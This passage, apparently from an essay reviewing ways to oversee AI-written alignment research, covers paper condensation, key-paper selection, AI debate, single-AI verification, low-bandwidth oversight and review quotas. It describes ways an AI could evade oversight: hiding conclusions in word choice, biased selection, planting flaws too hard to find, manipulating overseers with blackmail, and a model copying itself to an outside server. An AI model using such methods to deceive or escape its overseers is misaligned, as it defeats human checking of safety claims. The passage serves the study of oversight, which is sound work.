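Condensed papers that simply replace the false conclusion with the true one get the worst score. Adding a warning to an accurate summary does not change the score, but it takes up space that could hold details that would raise it. Training on this score would therefore give an agent no reason to look for a mistake that all the papers share.

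A human reader might still find an assumption that underlies many of the conclusions. Stating it helps the predicting agent predict those conclusions, so good condensed papers would often include it. People are more likely to question an assumption when it appears in all five papers they read than when it is scattered across a thousand. But if the predicting agent already takes the assumption for granted, stating it adds nothing, just as readers don't need to see the U after a Q. Agents with the same weights probably take many of the same things for granted, so it might help to use a predicting agent from a different developer.

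The score also gives little weight to rare results. If one paper in a thousand reports that the model tried to copy itself to an outside server, leaving that paper out lowers the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Developers could give important papers more weight, but somebody would have to decide which were important.

Training hard on the score might produce papers that help the predicting agent more than they help people. A thousand yes-or-no conclusions fit into 1,000 bits, about a fifteenth of what a short paper carries. The agent writing a paper could in principle hide them all in its choice of wording, and the paper would then get a perfect score while teaching people very little.

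Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The exercise would be a good test of condensation. Researchers could plant one false assumption in every paper and see whether people who read only the condensed versions noticed it.

### Choosing the key papers

People could instead ask an agent to pick the ten most important papers out of the thousand. They could then read original research and rerun its code on its data. But they would have to trust the agent's judgement about what the other 990 papers add. Bowkis and colleagues see this approach as replacing one problem with another.

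An agent that picks ten papers out of a thousand has about 78 bits of choice, which is easily enough to change what readers conclude. In the example above, 100 papers found the model dishonest. Ten papers chosen at random would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. An agent could leave out all 100 without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps because papers with clean results are easier to follow and look more important.

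People can test the agent's selection by also reading ten random papers, which would take only another 30 hours. If several of the random papers report dishonesty and none of the chosen ones do, that suggests the selection is biased. This test would not expose a faulty assumption that all thousand papers share.

### Judging one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AIs argue about whether a claim is right until they narrow their disagreement to something small enough for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out how much human judgement this requires.

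In one version of AI debate, the first AI writes out its whole argument and the second flags one step as wrong. A person checks only that step. If people's judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed is the same whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. Checking a million steps at one minute each would take a person more than nine working years.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that a person with enough time could verify the whole argument by checking every step, and that both AIs can accurately predict how people would judge any step, so that an honest AI can find its opponent's mistake. If people could not check an argument step by step, a dishonest AI may be able to quickly write one with a flaw that would take an honest AI impossibly long to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open.

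Under the debate proposal, people would judge debates only while the AIs are in training. After that, users would accept the first AI's answer unless the second AI objected. They would have to trust that the second AI still looks for mistakes as hard as it did in training.

People also disagree, so debates take more human effort. Suppose an AI is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would call that study flawed. If its opponent disputes this estimate, a group of people look at the study, and the first AI wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed.

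The number of judgements needed now depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to people's opinions. If the chance of a "yes" changes by one percentage point at every step, the chance of reaching the conclusion may change by up to *K* points. The number of judgements grows in proportion to *K*². For an argument of *T* steps, debate saves work only if *K* is much smaller than √*T*, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

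Many arguments are too sensitive for this method. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 human judgements that must all be "yes". If the probability of each yes drops from 100% to 99%, the probability that all 100 are yes drops from 100% to 37%. A one-point change has moved the conclusion by 63 points, so *K* is about 63 and *K*² is nearly 4,000, and it would be simpler to check all 100 steps.

A fixed number of judgements can also be very large. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' procedure as written, people would have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times even if *K* were 1. They chose the constants to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use smaller ones. The right side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of debates, so people would have to hold several debates and accept the majority result.

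### Checking one AI without an opponent

Debate works only if the two AIs are equally able and at least one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI can sometimes prove its case without an opponent. The paper's main method works when a conclusion is robust, meaning it would not change even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

The AI first commits to all the judgements it claims people would make, so that it can't change them later. People then check a random sample. To support a false conclusion, the AI would have to falsify more than a share ε of the judgements, so about 1/ε checks have a good chance of catching it. If the conclusion still holds with up to 5% of the judgements wrong, 20 checks would expose a cheating AI about 64% of the time. A longer argument doesn't need more checks, as with sampling papers. The most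 efficient version works only if the AI can't break the cryptography it uses.

A single check is enough if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which is a simple kind of formula. That may suit questions about a database, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a formula. No method of this kind can work for every argument, because if one wrong judgement would change the conclusion, people have to check them all.

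Neither paper reports an experiment with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified one of their theorems in Lean, and Chen, Kalai and Xi leave practical tests to future work. Both papers also treat human judgement, apart from random variation, as the standard of truth. If people would consistently misjudge a step, an AI could win by predicting their mistake.

### Evidence that people must weigh together

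Debate suits a deductive argument, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment instead combines many probabilities, and that existing debate methods don't handle the connections between them.

In the earlier example, ten papers each have a 20% chance of misleading. If an AI wrongly treated them as independent, a person who checked any one of the ten figures would still find it correct. She would have to compare all ten papers to catch the mistake, so the disputed step is almost as large as the whole assessment.

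The opposing AI could make the person's job easier by naming an assumption the papers share. She could then check whether each paper depends on it. But the AI has to find the assumption first, and an argument that ruled out every possible connection would be very long, because ten papers form 1,013 groups of two or more and a hundred form about 10^30. In the caffeine example, researchers avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a statistical formula for combining the studies. Alignment researchers have no accepted formula for combining evidence that an AI is safe.

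Random checks don't solve this problem either, because reviewers who share the papers' false assumption would miss the mistake however many checks they made.

### Giving each person a short message

A debating AI might also win by manipulating the judge. Low-bandwidth oversight tries to prevent this by showing each person too little text for an AI to manipulate them with. It is a version of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. A person, called the overseer, breaks a task into parts and gives them to AI assistants. Developers train a new assistant to do what the overseer and assistants did together, then repeat the process with this better assistant.

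*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders 2018) contrasts low-bandwidth oversight with high-bandwidth oversight, where the overseer may spend between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever the task involves. During that reading, a message such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could turn the overseer against the system. Any copies of the overseer would be vulnerable to the same message, so it could spread to all of them. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore sees only messages from a limited set.

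Like a low-bandwidth oracle, this design depends on keeping each message too short to be harmful. But the group as a whole can handle any amount of information, because overseers can pass material on without reading it. The oracles that split a dangerous message between them succeeded because somebody read both halves together, which nobody does in this design.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says he would feel fairly safe with 10^8 possible messages (about 27 bits) and quite unsafe with 10^30 (about 100 bits). Saunders estimates that 27 to 100 bits is 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. At one bit per character, it would be about 5 to 18 words.

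Christiano also suggests a way to test the limit; Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle design had no such test. Ten people who each tried a new message every 30 seconds could test about 2 million a year. If they were skilled enough to find harmful messages 50 times as often as a random search would, their work would be equivalent to testing 100 million random messages. Christiano would be surprised if they found one that worked on a careful overseer. Finding none would be reassuring, although a far more intelligent AI might think of messages that the testers didn't.

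The drawback of splitting up a task is that nobody sees the whole of it. Christiano's example is translating a sentence without letting any translator read all of it. People who speak two languages often can't explain how they translate, so they can't pass that skill on in pieces. The translation gets worse, and eventually the group may be able to do little more than look up words in a dictionary.

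Research would suffer in the same way. Suppose an agent tests a model for hidden aims using a file called "scheming_test.py". One person is asked "Did the model behave well in every run?" and another is asked "Did every run start correctly?" Both answer yes, and neither sees the file name. Somebody reading the whole experiment might notice that the name reveals the test to the model. The low-bandwidth group would notice only if someone had thought to ask about such clues. It would also struggle to spot an assumption shared by ten papers, since no overseer would read even one of them in full.

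Debate may recover some of the lost ability. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters described an image to a judge who could look at only one pixel. A debater might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend that claim with simpler ones about lines and angles. Christiano thinks an honest debater can win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, though, and the case for releasing an AI is harder to divide into agreed parts than a picture is.

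Splitting up a task can also create new dangers. An overseer might ask what the user values, and then ask which action best serves those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but if the first answer is wrong, the second answer will be an action chosen to fit the wrong values.

Saunders points out that people could write down the overseer's reply to every possible message and use the list instead of the overseer. So people have to trust that somebody has worked out in advance how to do the task using only such a list. Understanding this made him more nervous about Christiano's approach. For alignment research, it would mean spelling out the judgement that experts now use but cannot explain.

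### Limiting how much enters review

People can still review each task in full if they accept fewer tasks. Naito proposes that institutions fix the number of hours reviewers work each week and carry unfinished reviews over to the next. Each submission then gets a proper review, but the queue will keep growing if submissions arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, so Naito also recommends limiting how much each person may submit. In 2026, one large preprint server introduced a limit of two papers a month.

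If institutions limit only the number of papers, authors will write longer ones, and an agent could easily merge ten papers into one. Naito suggests scoring submissions by features that a computer can count. In the simplest version, a paper with twice the usual length, references and figures scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A high score makes a paper harder to submit, but authors would learn to get around this too.

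In Naito's simulations, the full set of limits delays overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. By the tenth year, half of the work still exceeds reviewers' capacity, compared with 82% without the limits. By the twentieth year, the share exceeds 90% with or without them. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and the advantage mostly disappears if authors learn to beat the scoring within about six years. A three-year delay could still be very valuable if the most dangerous period of AI development is short.

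An AI company can decide how many of its agents' papers to review. Suppose the agents finish thirty papers a week, three of them flawed. Reviewers can thoroughly check five chosen at random and catch 80% of the flaws in them, or skim all thirty and catch 20%. Either way, they accept every sound paper they look at.

| Each week | Quick look at all thirty | Thorough check of five |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers accepted | 27 | 4.5 |
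| Flawed papers accepted | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of accepted papers that are flawed | 8% | 2% |
| Chance that ten accepted papers include a flawed one | 57% | 20% |

The company loses more than 22 sound papers a week by using the thorough checks. If it wants ideas for new experiments, the checks are not worth that loss, because the experiments will expose many of the bad ideas. If it is deciding whether to release a powerful AI based on ten papers, the extra checking is worth much more.

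The company could keep the other 25 papers, and agents could continue exploring with them without adding to verification debt, as long as everyone treated them as provisional. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map that shows what each claim depends on, where it came from and who has checked it. Before any important decision, an accountable person would have to confirm that somebody has checked the claims it depends on, or openly accept the remaining risk.

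If a release depended on claims from 40 papers out of a thousand, people would have to read for 120 hours instead of 3,000. The map would also show when many of those claims rested on one assumption, and which claims to reopen if that assumption proved false. AI agents could draw most of the map, but experts would have to confirm it. It would miss any assumption that nobody had written down. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. They have not tested the method.

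Even 40 papers may be too many to check in depth. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, suggest ranking possible checks by a score:

*priority* ∝ *fit* × *uncertainty* × *value* × *neglect* × *independence* × *gain* / *cost*

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the claim, and value is how much it matters whether the claim is true. A claim gets a higher score if the evidence is unsettled, if few people have examined it, and if the checker doesn't share a laboratory, model or code with its authors. Gain is how much a check of a given depth would add. Zong and Zhang would also record the depth of each check, which ranges from noting what a paper is about to repeating its experiment with new data, so that ten people who skimmed a paper don't outweigh one who audited it.

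They offer the formula as an untested starting point, and it would need some adjustment for safety decisions. A claim that matters ten times as much as another but takes twenty times as long to check gets half the priority, even if a release depends on it. An assumption that everyone takes for granted has very low uncertainty, so it would rarely reach the top of the list. Reviewers would need to set aside some time for claims that nobody doubts.
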